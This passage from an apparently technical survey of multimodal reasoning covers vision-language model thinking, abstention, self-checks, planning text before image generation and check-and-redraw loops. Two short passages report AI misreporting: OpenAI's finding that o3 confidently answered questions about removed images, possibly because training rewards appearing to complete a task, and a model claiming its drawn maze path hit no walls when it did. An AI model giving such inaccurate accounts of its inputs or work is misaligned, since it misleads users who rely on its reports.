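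Thinking doesn't always help with tasks that seem to need reasoning. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered average accuracy from 29.2% to 20.2% on questions about volume and from 55.8% to 48.4% on counting visible floors. The limit of 1,024 tokens may have cut off some reasoning traces before they reached an answer.

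### Fewer false objects through abstention

Abstention can make visual results misleading, as it can text results. Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, gave two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B the same 1,000 adversarial POPE questions, half of which asked about an absent object.

| Version | Right | Wrong | No clear answer | False "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 87.4% | 12.6% | 0% | 51 |
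| With thinking | 71.0% | 6.9% | 22.1% | 34 |

Thinking greatly lowered accuracy but also reduced the number of invented objects, and both changes came largely from unanswered questions. The thinking version reached no answer on 31.4% of the questions about absent objects. It invented an object in 9.9% of the 343 it did answer, compared with 10.2% for the version without thinking. It did overlook fewer real objects, about 8% of the questions it answered about objects that were present, compared with 15%, although the questions it left unanswered may have been the hardest.

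The two versions also differ in training, so the trace may not account for the whole difference. Two thinking models from other developers, GLM-4.1V-9B and InternVL3-8B, answered almost every question and scored 86.4% and 87.2%.

Thinking also made the entropy of the answer a worse guide to whether a "yes" was true or false. In the version without thinking, entropy separated the two with an AUROC of 0.899. With thinking, this fell to 0.492, about the same as chance, which is a much larger loss than Cheng and colleagues found for text. GLM kept an AUROC of 0.716, so thinking doesn't always remove the signal.

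The length of the trace still helped somewhat to identify wrong answers, because Qwen reasoned longer when it was wrong. Withholding the unresolved answers and the 20% with the longest traces left 62.7% of the questions, with 93.8% accuracy. But the version without thinking reached 96.7% accuracy on a similar share of the questions when Singal withheld its least certain answers. Thinking seems to offer no advantage for questions this simple.

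A model that reasons only when necessary would avoid some of this. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking could answer 36.7% of a sample of 1,000 questions correctly without its reasoning stage. *ThinkWise* (2026) trains models to decide when to think, and its gains are largest on tests such as counting.

### When expectation overrides the picture

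A model can answer from prior knowledge instead of the image even without a long reasoning trace. On the edited pictures in VLMs-are-Biased, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right count 4.2% of the time, and chain-of-thought prompting raised this to only 9.6%. When Ding and colleagues replaced the picture with a sentence stating the count, the model answered every question correctly, so arithmetic didn't cause the errors.

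To test whether the model had detected the change, they asked it to draw a box around every instance of the feature in question, such as each leg of a pig. Among pairs of original and edited pictures where the number of boxes differed, the model's answer changed in only 10.9%. The model could often locate the extra leg, but it still gave the usual number when asked how many legs there were.

The image seems to trigger the familiar answer. Qwen gave the familiar number for 16.6% of the edited items without the image and for 75.9% with it. A control that only checks whether the answer changes when the image is removed would therefore wrongly suggest that the model used the image properly.

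### Checking a description against the image

If a model can locate something that it fails to report, a separate check should be able to catch the mistake. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) built such a check for image descriptions, much like chain-of-verification for text:

1. A language model picks out the main objects in the draft, such as a dog and a sofa.
2. It writes questions about them, such as whether there is a dog and what colour it is.
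3. An object detector looks for each object and counts it, and a separate visual question-answering model answers the questions about attributes.
4. The software turns the results into short statements about the picture.
5. The language model revises the draft to fit these statements and adds the positions of the objects.

On POPE, this raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for MiniGPT-4 and 24 for mPLUG-Owl, two models from 2023. Gains this large are less surprising given that MiniGPT-4 started at about 55%, close to guessing, and that POPE tests exactly what an object detector is built to determine. Its questions are also yes-or-no, so detecting a wrong answer is enough to correct it.

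There is little evidence on how much the full procedure would help current models, but newer experiments have tested parts of it. Ding and colleagues had each model mark the relevant objects itself and put the resulting boxes into the prompt before the question. These are the accuracies with the larger number of visual tokens:

| Test and model | Direct answer | Own boxes first |
|---|---|---|
| VLMs-are-Biased, Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.1% | 29.8% |
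| VLMs-are-Biased, InternVL3.5-8B | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| BEAF, removed objects, Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| BEAF, removed objects, InternVL3.5-8B | 61.9% | 64.9% |

When the models marked objects first, their answers followed the boxes, even when the boxes were wrong. Qwen's boxes gave the right count for 43.7% of the edited pictures and InternVL's for 13.0%, which explains why only Qwen improved there. On BEAF, Qwen sometimes drew a box where the removed object had been. It got 46.7% of those questions right when it answered directly, but none with the false box in the prompt. A check by the same model can therefore make it fail questions it would otherwise get right. A separate detector may avoid this, but only if it makes different mistakes from the model.

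A general request to review the answer did worse. Sammani and colleagues had models reason step by step and then refine their reasoning. On RealWorldQA, all seven Qwen models scored lower after refinement than after reasoning once. The three Qwen2.5-VL models lost the most accuracy, falling from about 70% with a direct answer to between 48% and 50% after refinement. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 69.5% with a direct answer to 72.0% after reasoning, then fell to 68.6% after refinement. Text-only models often lost accuracy in the same way.

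Taking a majority vote among several traces scored higher than using a single trace on RealWorldQA for all seven models, although three models still scored lower with voting than with a direct answer. Voting also took much longer, at 44.8 seconds per question for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 5.9 for one trace and 0.1 for a direct answer.

Some researchers now use the check to produce training data instead of running it for every user. Fang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL the picture, the right answer and other models' reasoning, and had it check the reasoning sentence by sentence and correct anything the picture didn't support. They then trained those models to prefer the corrected versions.

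### Cropping, marking and drawing

A model can go back to the picture instead of continuing from a description of it in words. The simplest way is to crop the relevant area and enlarge it, which gives a small object more visual tokens. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the V\* benchmark from 82.7% to 88.5%. It lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 67.0%, because the boxes that model chose for cropping rarely contained the object.

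*ViThinker* (2026) compares several methods that bring visual information back into the reasoning. On vision-centred tests, they all clearly beat reasoning in text alone, which scored 3.2% below the plain Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Many of these methods need additional training, so their advantage doesn't come only from returning to the visual information.

*Reasoning with Image Generation* (Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting models create new pictures with an image generator that they instruct in ordinary language. For example, a model can request a floor plan that combines two photographs of a room to work out where two objects are, or have a line drawn along an object's path to predict a collision.

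The method outperformed text-only reasoning on most of six tasks, by up to 24% when tracing dashed lines between numbers and letters. Removing only the image generator lowered performance on all six. But a specialised tool can work better when it fits the task. On judging depth, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.7% without tools, 94.6% with the generator and 98.9% with a fixed set of tools that included a depth estimator. The drawings also vary between attempts, so in the floor-plan task another model chose each drawing from ten candidates.

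A drawing can introduce its own hallucinations. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that planned a route through a maze and drew it. The drawn path went through walls and didn't match the plan, but the model stated that it reached the end "without hitting any walls". The researchers trained Bagel, an open model that can read and draw pictures, to detect such errors and draw more accurately. Its score on mazes rose from 10.1% to 70.6%. Practice on mazes probably accounts for some of the gain, because they trained a separate model for each type of puzzle on thousands of examples.

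*See2Think* (2026) found that correct drawings often brought little net benefit, while corrupted ones could still lower accuracy. Reasoning directly from the original image worked best on flat diagrams and puzzles. When a geometry problem already comes with a clear diagram, drawing another mainly adds a chance to make a mistake. No method had a clear advantage on real-world scenes.

### Questions about images that aren't there

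OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and measured how often models still answered confidently. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), o3 did so 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

Both are reasoning models, so the ability to reason doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI suggests that models may learn such behaviour because training rewards them for appearing to complete a task, much as right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing.

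The improvement wasn't permanent. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that GPT-5.2 Thinking was at first more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts with strict requirements, such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed instead of pointing out that there was no image. Prompts that require a fixed format should therefore include an option for missing or unreadable images.

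Models can also get a fair number of these questions right by guessing, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the picture. Without any image, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.1% on the multiple-choice geometry problems in MathVerse and 33.0% on V\*.

### Sound and video

There is much less evidence on audio and video, and most of it measures overall accuracy rather than invented sounds or events. Models take in recordings much as they take in images, using an encoder that turns short stretches into tokens. For video, the software usually selects individual frames. If it takes 64 frames from a ten-minute video, they are about nine seconds apart, and an event that falls between two of them never reaches the model.

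Early attempts to make audio models reason were disappointing. *Reinforcement Learning Outperforms Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found no significant benefit from explicit reasoning on questions about recordings. *Step-Audio-R1* (2025) reports that audio models had generally done better with little or no reasoning, and attributes this to models reasoning about a text version of the recording instead of its sound. For example, a model asked about the mood of a song might discuss the lyrics and ignore the melody.

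Step-Audio-R1, an audio model trained on reasoning that refers to what can be heard, outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro across a range of audio tests. This suggests that longer reasoning can help with sound if the model is trained to base that reasoning on the recording. It doesn't show that asking an ordinary audio model to think step by step would have the same effect.

For video, *VideoHallucer* (2024) tested a prompt-based self-check in which the model answers a question, explains its answer and then answers again. This improved resistance to hallucination by an average of 5.4% across the models tested. Those models are now old, and newer video models may not benefit, since self-refinement made image models perform worse.

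## Writing text before drawing an image

Writing text before drawing helps an image generator mainly by settling what the picture should show. If a user asks for a picture of Einstein's favourite musical instrument, the text can name the violin. It helps much less with getting the number of objects right, and an instruction to leave something out can make that thing more likely to appear.

### Two ways for a picture to be wrong

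A generated image can contradict the request. It may show five dogs when the user asked for four, or a blue cup and a red plate when the user asked for a red cup and a blue plate. An object may also be on the wrong side of another, or appear when the request excluded it.

An image can also contradict a fact that the request relies on. These errors are harder to spot. If a request for Einstein's favorite musical instrument produces a piano, the image does show a musical instrument, and only someone who knows that he preferred the violin will notice the mistake. A request doesn't specify most of the picture, so an unrequested lamp in the background is not usually a hallucination.

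*GenEval*, by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), tests whether generated images match their prompts. Its 553 prompts are built from templates such as "a photo of a/an [COLOR] [OBJECT]". They cover six tasks: showing one object, two different objects, two to four objects of the same kind, an object in a given colour, two objects in given positions, and two objects that each have their own colour. An object detector finds and counts the objects and compares their positions, and a second model identifies the colours. An image scores 1 if it matches everything the prompt specifies and 0 otherwise, and the overall score is the average of the six task scores.

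GenEval's verdicts matched those of human annotators 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. None of the templates includes a request for something to be absent, and in the one- and two-object tasks, extra objects don't count as errors.

*WISE*, by Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), tests the facts. Its 1,000 prompts cover culture, time and place, and natural science, and they avoid naming the subject where possible. The generator has to know, for example, what a "tadpole that has undergone metamorphosis" looks like. GPT-4o rates each image from 0 to 2 for its consistency with the prompt, its realism and its aesthetic quality. The final score is

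(0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × aesthetic quality) / 2

A beautiful, realistic picture of entirely the wrong thing therefore scores 0.30. The open model Janus-Pro-7B scored 0.35, and the widely used generator FLUX.1-dev scored 0.50.

### How text reaches the picture

A language model continues directly from its reasoning trace to the answer, but an image system has to turn its text into a picture and may lose information when it does.

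One design combines a language model with a frozen image generator, whose weights stay fixed. The language model acts as a planner and turns the request into a more detailed prompt. A text encoder converts this prompt into vectors, which guide the generator as it gradually turns random noise into an image. The generator receives nothing else from the planner, so anything the encoder leaves out can't affect the image.

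A unified model writes the planning text and draws the picture itself. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Bagel, which has separate weights for text and for drawing. The two parts share attention, so the drawing part can use every word of the planning text. Janus-Pro instead draws a picture patch by patch as a sequence of tokens, each depending on the text and the earlier patches.

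Even a unified model may not follow the plan it wrote, because it learned to generate images mostly from pictures paired with descriptions of the finished result rather than instructions for making it.

### The gains from planning text

Before it draws, Bagel can write planning text, which some papers call a think block. This raised its score on WISE from 0.52 to 0.70. It also helped with editing. When a user asked Bagel to surround a statue with "the national flower of the country that invented sushi", it identified the flower as cherry blossom in its planning text. On IntelligentBench, a set of editing tasks that require such reasoning, its score rose from 44.9 to 55.3.

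Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro-7B to plan an image before drawing it, in *T2I-R1*. For each request, the model wrote several plans and drew an image from each. A model of human preferences, an object detector and a model that answers questions about images then scored the images. Training made the plans and drawings that scored above average more likely. The score on WISE rose from 0.35 to 0.54, and the average on T2I-CompBench, a test of attributes and relations between objects, rose by about 13 points.

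The original Janus-Pro had neither the planning text nor the extra training, so those gains combine the two. Jiang and colleagues also trained each part separately:

| What the training improved | WISE, culture | T2I-CompBench, colour | T2I-CompBench, shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Planning text only | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Drawing only | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
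| Both | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Training only the drawing step produced most of the gain on colour and all of the gain on shape, since those prompts already state what to draw. It produced only about a fifth of the gain on cultural questions, where the model must work out what to draw. For example, the trained model can use its planning text to work out that the flower grown in the country where Amsterdam is located is the tulip, which the original model failed to do.

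*GoT* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more precise plan. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, first writes out the objects, their attributes, their relations and the coordinates for where they should go. An added module then uses this plan to guide the image generator. The team built a training set of over 9 million examples and reports significant improvements in drawing and editing. Users can also adjust the picture by changing a step in the reasoning. *GoT-R1* (2025) added reinforcement learning, which helped most with matching attributes to objects and with spatial relations.

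### Rewriting the prompt brings similar gains

Bagel's planning text often contains the words "The refined prompt is", followed by a long description of the picture. The benefit may therefore come from having a better prompt, regardless of whether Bagel writes it.

Niu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite the WISE prompts in plain terms. "Common plants for Mother's Day", for instance, became "Carnation". The scores for planning text in this table are those reported for Bagel and T2I-R1:

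| Model | Original prompt | With its own planning text | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.35 | 0.54 (after training, as T2I-R1) | 0.71 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.50 | – | 0.73 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.62 | – | 0.88 |

Without any extra training, Janus-Pro did much better with a rewritten prompt than T2I-R1 did with its own plans. These models could draw many of the subjects but had failed to work out what they were, which GPT-4o did for the rewritten prompts.

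In chemistry, Bagel's score rose from 0.39 to 0.58 when it wrote planning text first and to 0.81 when GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, so Bagel apparently lacked much of the chemistry knowledge. On cultural questions, it scored higher with its own text (0.76) than with GPT-4o's rewriting (0.68).

Rewriting can also help when the request already names everything. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RePrompt*, trained a small language model to reason about a request and then write a prompt for a frozen generator. These are FLUX's scores on GenEval with different rewriters:

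| Rewriter | Counting | Position | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| RePrompt | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 greatly improved the positions but made the counting worse. Reasoning ability alone doesn't explain these results, because DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4 on every measure in the table. RePrompt's training used the pictures its prompts produced, so it could learn which wording works for this generator. However, its training prompts followed GenEval's six templates, which probably accounts for some of the gain. On T2I-CompBench, which has more complex requests, its score for spatial relations rose from 0.25 to 0.33.

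A similar rewriter, *PromptEnhancer* (Wang, Xing and colleagues at Tencent, 2025), raised the accuracy of a frozen generator, HunyuanImage 2.1, by an average of 5.1 points across 24 kinds of instruction, and by 15 points on counting. The same team created the test, which covered the same 24 kinds as the reward used to train the rewriter.

Both trained rewriters write out their reasoning before the prompt, so their results don't show that reasoning is useless. But a frozen generator receives only the finished prompt, not the reasoning.

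### Replacing the planning text

Comparing a generator with planning on and off can't show why the text helps, because the text adds tokens, names the subject and describes details all at once. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, separated these effects by replacing Bagel's planning text with other texts. They kept the request, the generator's settings and the random seed the same, so each set of images started from identical noise.

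They define the value of a planning text t for a request p as

V(t | p) = E[s(x, p) | p, t] − E[s(x, p) | p]

where x is the image, s is its score and E is the average. The first term is the average score of images drawn from the request and the text, and the second is the average without the text. The usual on-off comparison measures V only for the text that the model writes itself.

The team used 215 WISE prompts. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B rated each image from 0 (wrong subject) to 2 (clearly correct), with the benchmark's explanation of the right answer in front of it but not the planning text. Without any planning text, Bagel averaged 0.87. Each gain in the table compares images for the same prompts, and the number after ± is the standard error:

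| Planning text | Average words | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Filler text | 139 | −0.05 ± 0.04 |
| Bagel's own reasoning | 131 | +0.40 ± 0.06 |
| Bagel's own name for the subject | 8 | +0.20 ± 0.05 |
| Another model's name for the subject | 8 | +0.18 ± 0.04 |
| One sentence from another model | 30 | +0.34 ± 0.05 |
| Reference description, then Bagel's own details | 132 | +0.48 ± 0.07 |
| Reference description | 37 | +0.64 ± 0.06 |

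The filler was general remarks about photography, such as that the lighting is soft and even. It didn't help, although filler can help language models recall facts. The length of Bagel's text therefore doesn't explain the gain.

The other model was Qwen3-8B, a small language model unrelated to Bagel. It was given only the request, and its one sentence worked about as well as Bagel's own reasoning, which was more than four times as long. A name alone produced only about half the gain, so some visual detail is useful. The reference description is WISE's own explanation, which gives the right answer. Adding Bagel's details to it lowered the score by 0.13, perhaps because they drew attention away from the subject.

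Automatic judges can be biased, so Xu and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second model, which ranked the texts in the same order. They also had two people rate images for 40 prompts. The human ratings confirmed that filler had no effect and that both Bagel's reasoning and the reference description helped, but not that the reference description was better than Bagel's reasoning. On these prompts, the reference description scored 0.38 points higher than Bagel's reasoning with the automatic judge, but only 0.03 higher with the human raters. The two texts should therefore count as equally good in this experiment, despite the gap in the table.

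The human comparison did not include the sentence from Qwen3-8B. Its near tie with Bagel's reasoning depends on the two automatic judges.

### When the model names the wrong subject

Bagel's text should help most when it identifies the subject correctly. To check this, Xu and colleagues asked Bagel in a separate prompt to name what each request referred to. It was right for 92 of 175 requests. They then compared the gains in the two groups:

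| Planning text | Bagel named the subject correctly | Bagel named it incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Bagel's own name for the subject | +0.33 | +0.05 |
| Bagel's own reasoning | +0.55 | +0.21 |
| Reference description | +0.67 | +0.56 |

They collected the names before choosing any planning text. This matters because the requests with correct names were also somewhat easier to draw, so comparing them with the average of all requests would have mixed the effect of the text with the effect of easier requests.

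A wrong name hardly changed the score because the picture was often wrong anyway. When Bagel was given the correct description instead, it drew much better pictures of subjects it had failed to name. It could draw these subjects but had not connected them with the request. For a request describing "a bird embodying French heritage", presumably the Gallic rooster, Bagel's own reasoning led to a spaniel in a palace.

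In chemistry, too, Bagel's own names did not raise the score, while the reference description raised it by 0.78, more than in any other subject.

The team also grouped requests by how well Bagel did without planning text. They used one random seed for the grouping and another to measure the gains, so that a single lucky or unlucky image would not distort the result. Bagel's reasoning added 0.61 points where the first image was completely wrong. Where it was completely right, the score changed by −0.07, which is not distinguishable from zero.

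Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the text helps identify the subject but doesn't improve the composition. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the second group already averaged 1.88 out of 2, so a better arrangement of the right objects could hardly have raised its score. The names and reference descriptions are more convincing evidence, since they change the information the generator has about the subject.

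Reasoning may still be necessary for finding the name. Qwen3-8B identified 49.3% of the subjects when it answered directly and 53.5% when it reasoned first. Reasoning corrected 29 wrong answers but made 20 right ones wrong, so the net gain could be due to chance. The result might differ with a stronger reasoning model or with riddles that take several steps.

### The same test on two other systems

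The team repeated the experiment with T2I-R1 and with a planner that writes prompts for SDXL, a frozen generator from 2023. The planner was Qwen3-8B. These are the gains over each system's own score without planning text:

| Planning text | Bagel | T2I-R1 | Planner with SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler text | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| The system's own plan | +0.40 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| One sentence from Qwen3-8B | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.30 |
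| Reference description | +0.64 | +0.76 | +0.41 |

One good sentence seems to do as well as the system's own plan, but the evidence that it does better is weak. The single sentence scored higher than the longer plan on the two added systems, but with the second judge this advantage disappeared for T2I-R1 and shrank to 0.05 points for SDXL, about one standard error.

T2I-R1 gained less from its own plans than I would expect after so much training. Its instructions are to include only what the request states, which doesn't suit WISE, where the request deliberately leaves out the answer.

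### Text that the generator never reads

SDXL has a more basic problem. Its text encoder, CLIP, reads at most 77 tokens and ignores the rest. If K is this limit and E(u) is the encoder's output for a text u, then

E(u) = E(u₁ … u_K)

so two prompts with the same first K tokens produce the same image. The planner didn't know about the limit. Its plans had a median length of 117 tokens, and 93% of them were too long.

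Xu and colleagues cut the plans off at 75 tokens and generated the images again. Of 286 images, 272 were byte-for-byte identical to the originals, and the average score hardly changed, so the text after the cut had almost no effect.

The planner usually named the subject early enough for the encoder to keep the name. In 95% of plans, the name appeared within the first 19 tokens, so the encoder mostly lost later details. When the team told the planner the length limit, its plans shrank to 47 tokens and the gain rose from 0.18 to 0.28. These shorter plans still worked only about as well as a single sentence identifying the subject.

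Users of such generators can apply this result by putting the subject and the most important details first. This advice doesn't apply to every generator. Bagel can process much longer text, and moving details to the end of a plan didn't hurt its results.

### Colours get through, but numbers often don't

WISE mostly tests whether the generator finds the right subject. Xu and colleagues tested whether planning text can also control the composition, using 335 GenEval prompts on Bagel. Bagel's own planning text raised accuracy only from 88.0% to 90.4%, and text that simply restated the request did equally well.

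Correct positions rose from 84.8% to 91.4%, while correct counts rose only from 44.7% to 47.4%, even though counting had by far the most room for improvement. The figures aren't comparable with published GenEval scores, because the team used its own version of the scoring software and left out the task with two coloured objects.

In a more direct test, they wrote 20 short requests that left four things open, and put the missing instructions into the planning text. One request was for a photo of a kitchen windowsill. The plan called for a green watering can, exactly two small potted plants, a glass jar to the left of the can and no cat. Bagel drew each scene three times. The table gives the share of images that followed each instruction:

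| Instruction | Not mentioned anywhere | In the planning text | In the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 22% | 80% | 95% |
| Number | 18% | 35% | 43% |
| Left or right | 55% | 57% | 70% |
| Absence of an object | 83% | 70% | 73% |

The first column shows how often the picture matched by chance. An object has an even chance of being on the left, so 57% means the plan had no measurable effect on position. Moving the instructions into the request helped a little with each of them, but Bagel still drew the wrong number more than half the time. Most of the difficulty is therefore in drawing, not in using a separate plan.

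T2I-R1 and SDXL showed a similar pattern. Naming the colour raised the share of correct pictures by 53 percentage points for T2I-R1 and 45 for SDXL, and stating the number raised it by 15 and 10. T2I-R1 was unusually sensitive to wording. Rephrasing a plan without changing its meaning lowered its colour accuracy by 37 points, compared with 10 for Bagel. Training may have made it depend on the phrasing of its own plans.

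The SDXL results also confirm the effect of the 77-token limit. When the team put the same four instructions after 71 words of general advice, SDXL's colour accuracy fell from 67% to 20%, no better than when the plan didn't mention the colour.

Xu and colleagues conclude that neither better plans nor better prompts will fix composition, because generators don't follow written instructions about it. They tested only 20 scenes and three older generators, which is too little to support such a general conclusion. GPT-4's rewriting nearly tripled FLUX's score for position, and Bagel usually got positions right on GenEval, where each request contains only two objects and one relation. Generators may struggle mainly when they have to follow several instructions at once. The judge could also have miscounted some objects, since it was Qwen3-VL-8B, the same model that gave the usual number of legs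 for animals with an extra one.

### Why "no bottle" can produce a bottle

Both Bagel and SDXL were more likely to draw an object when told to leave it out. Bagel omitted the object from 83% of its pictures when it wasn't mentioned, but from only 70% when the planning text said there was no such object in the scene.

An object's name seems to affect the picture more than the "no" in front of it. Changing the plan to say that the object was clearly visible raised the share of Bagel's pictures containing it by 37 percentage points, so the generator does respond to the name. Captions normally describe what a photograph shows, not what is missing from it, so a generator trained on captions will have seen "bottle" mostly with pictures of bottles.

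Bagel's 13-point drop is not statistically significant by itself, and the instruction made no difference for T2I-R1. SDXL provides some further support. It omitted the object from 70% of its pictures when "no bottle" came at the start of the plan, and from 82% when the same sentence came after the token limit, the same rate as when the plan never mentioned the object. Xu and colleagues also cite *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark that found such reversals with ordinary prompts.

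A planner could avoid this problem by leaving the unwanted object out of the prompt. If someone asks for noodles without scallions, the prompt can describe only the noodles, the beef and the broth. The generator may still add scallions if similar dishes in its training images often have them.

### Plans with coordinates and newer generators

Xu and colleagues did not test systems that receive coordinates as well as text, such as *GoT*. They expect different results from these systems because coordinates can specify an object's position without words such as "left". The improvement in spatial relations in *GoT-R1* fits that expectation, but the reinforcement learning could also explain it. Replacing the coordinates with wrong ones and changing nothing else would distinguish between the two explanations.

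Newer systems handle most of the simple requests in GenEval. The best generator in the original study got 61% of its images right overall, but only about 15% when the request specified positions. *RAISE* (2026) reaches 94% overall, although it also checks and redraws its pictures.

OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o scored 0.80 on WISE, compared with 0.70 for Bagel with planning text. Deng and colleagues took the GPT-4o score from another research group. The comparison may favor GPT-4o, because the standard judge on WISE is an earlier version of the same model. It also doesn't show how much planning text contributes, since OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4o produces its images.

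## Checking a drawn image and drawing again

A system can check a picture after drawing it and correct the parts that don't match the request. This helps most when a request contains many requirements. In the best-controlled test so far, checking and correcting beat drawing the same number of pictures and keeping the best one. But a checker that finds faults in correct pictures can make the results worse with every round.

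### From a request to a list of questions

The method relies on question lists that researchers first developed to score image generators. In *TIFA* (2023), a language model turns each request into questions with known answers, and a vision-language model answers them from the picture. The picture's score is the share of answers that match. The test set contains about 4,000 requests and 25,000 questions.

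*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found several problems with such lists. The question "Is there a blue motorcycle?" tests two things at once, so a "no" could mean that the motorcycle is missing or that it is the wrong colour. Some lists tested the same thing twice, which gave one part of the request too much weight. Vision-language models also gave contradictory answers, such as that there was no motorcycle and that the motorcycle was blue.

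In their method, a language model breaks the request into the smallest claims that can be true or false, about objects, properties, relations and features of the whole picture, such as its lighting. It turns each claim into one yes-or-no question and records which questions depend on others. The software can then skip, for example, the question about a motorcycle's colour if the image has no motorcycle. In a manual check of 30 requests, the questions covered every detail human annotators listed, and 96.5% of them tested a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's.

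For the request "two red cups to the left of a plate", the list might look like this:

| | Question | Ask only if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are there any cups? | – |
| 2 | Are there exactly two cups? | 1 is "yes" |
| 3 | Are the cups red? | 1 is "yes" |
| 4 | Is there a plate? | – |
| 5 | Are the cups to the left of the plate? | 1 and 4 are "yes" |

A system can use the list to correct the picture as well as to score it:

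1. The generator draws the request. Suppose the picture shows three red cups to the left of a plate.
2. A vision-language model answers the questions from the picture. It answers "no" to question 2 and adds that there are three cups, so the picture scores 4 out of 5.
3. A language model turns the failure into a revised prompt, such as "a pair of red cups side by side, with a plate to their right", or into an edit, such as "remove the cup on the far left".
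4. The system draws again or edits the picture, then asks all five questions again, because the new version may have two cups but no plate.
5. It stops when every answer is "yes" or when it reaches a set number of rounds.

A revised prompt starts the picture afresh, whereas an edit should leave the correct parts alone.

### Checking against the request instead of memory

In chain-of-verification without outside evidence, the same model writes the draft and checks it, so it can repeat its mistake. In the cups example, the request gives the right number and the picture shows the wrong one, so the checker only has to count. A vision-language model may count three cups correctly even if the generator has trouble drawing two.

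This advantage disappears when the request depends on a fact that the checker lacks. Suppose a user asks for a picture of Einstein's favourite musical instrument, and the language model that writes the questions wrongly identifies it as the piano. The list will include "Is there a piano?", so the checker will reject a correct picture of a violin, however carefully it inspects the image, and the system will replace it with a wrong one.

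Puzzles cause a similar problem, because the checker has to solve the puzzle before it can judge a picture of the solution. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-C1*, divide the checker's error into two parts:

error = error in working out the answer + error in comparing the picture with it

Giving the checker a picture of the correct solution removes the first part. An image editor trained with this kind of checker scored 85.3 on mazes and 90.0 on Sudoku, compared with 67.8 and 77.7 when the checker didn't have the solution. Someone who wants a new picture rarely has the correct one to compare it with, so this mainly helps in training.

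The checker and the generator can also share a weakness. Several systems below use Qwen3-VL-8B, which often miscounted legs in edited pictures, as their checker or as the starting point for it.

### Choosing among finished and unfinished pictures

The simplest way to use a checker is to draw several pictures and keep the one it rates best. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (January 2025) tested this in *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* on Show-o, a model that fills in a picture over 18 steps, so they could check either the partial pictures or the finished one. They asked the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision whether each picture matched the request, and chose among 20 candidates by the probability the model gave to "yes".

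These are the GenEval scores:

| Method | Counting | Position | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Best of 20, trained checker, partial pictures | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Best of 20, untrained checker, finished pictures | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Best of 20, trained checker, finished pictures | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Best of 20, PARM | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Preference training, one picture | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
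| Preference training with PARM's guidance, then best of 20 with PARM | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Checking partial pictures hardly helped, because the early ones were too blurry to judge and the late ones looked too much alike. The team's own checker, PARM, assesses each picture once it is clear enough, drops the unpromising candidates and chooses among the rest when they are finished. It needed 400,000 training examples.

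Preference training changes the generator instead of choosing among its pictures. The researchers paired good and bad pictures for the same request and trained Show-o to make the good one more likely, then repeated this with pictures from the improved model. This improved the positioning of objects more than choosing did, but improved counting less.

The position scores suggest that the checker was missing correct pictures. If every request had an 11% chance of success with each picture, 20 candidates would include at least one correct picture about 90% of the time, and a perfect checker would find it. The trained checker reached only 25%. Some requests are probably much harder than others, which would lower the 90%, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

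GenEval's object detector, which scored the images, was a different kind of model from the checker. But the researchers trained the checker on new requests built from GenEval's templates, which probably helped.

PARM++ adds redrawing. It describes what is wrong with the chosen picture, and the generator redraws it up to three times. Show-o first had to be trained to use this feedback, and the training lowered its score for a single picture from 0.53 to 0.51. With 20 candidates and PARM++, the retrained version scored 0.61 without redrawing and 0.70 with it. But the original Show-o had reached 0.67 with PARM and no redrawing, so the net benefit was about 0.03.

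### Loops that need no training

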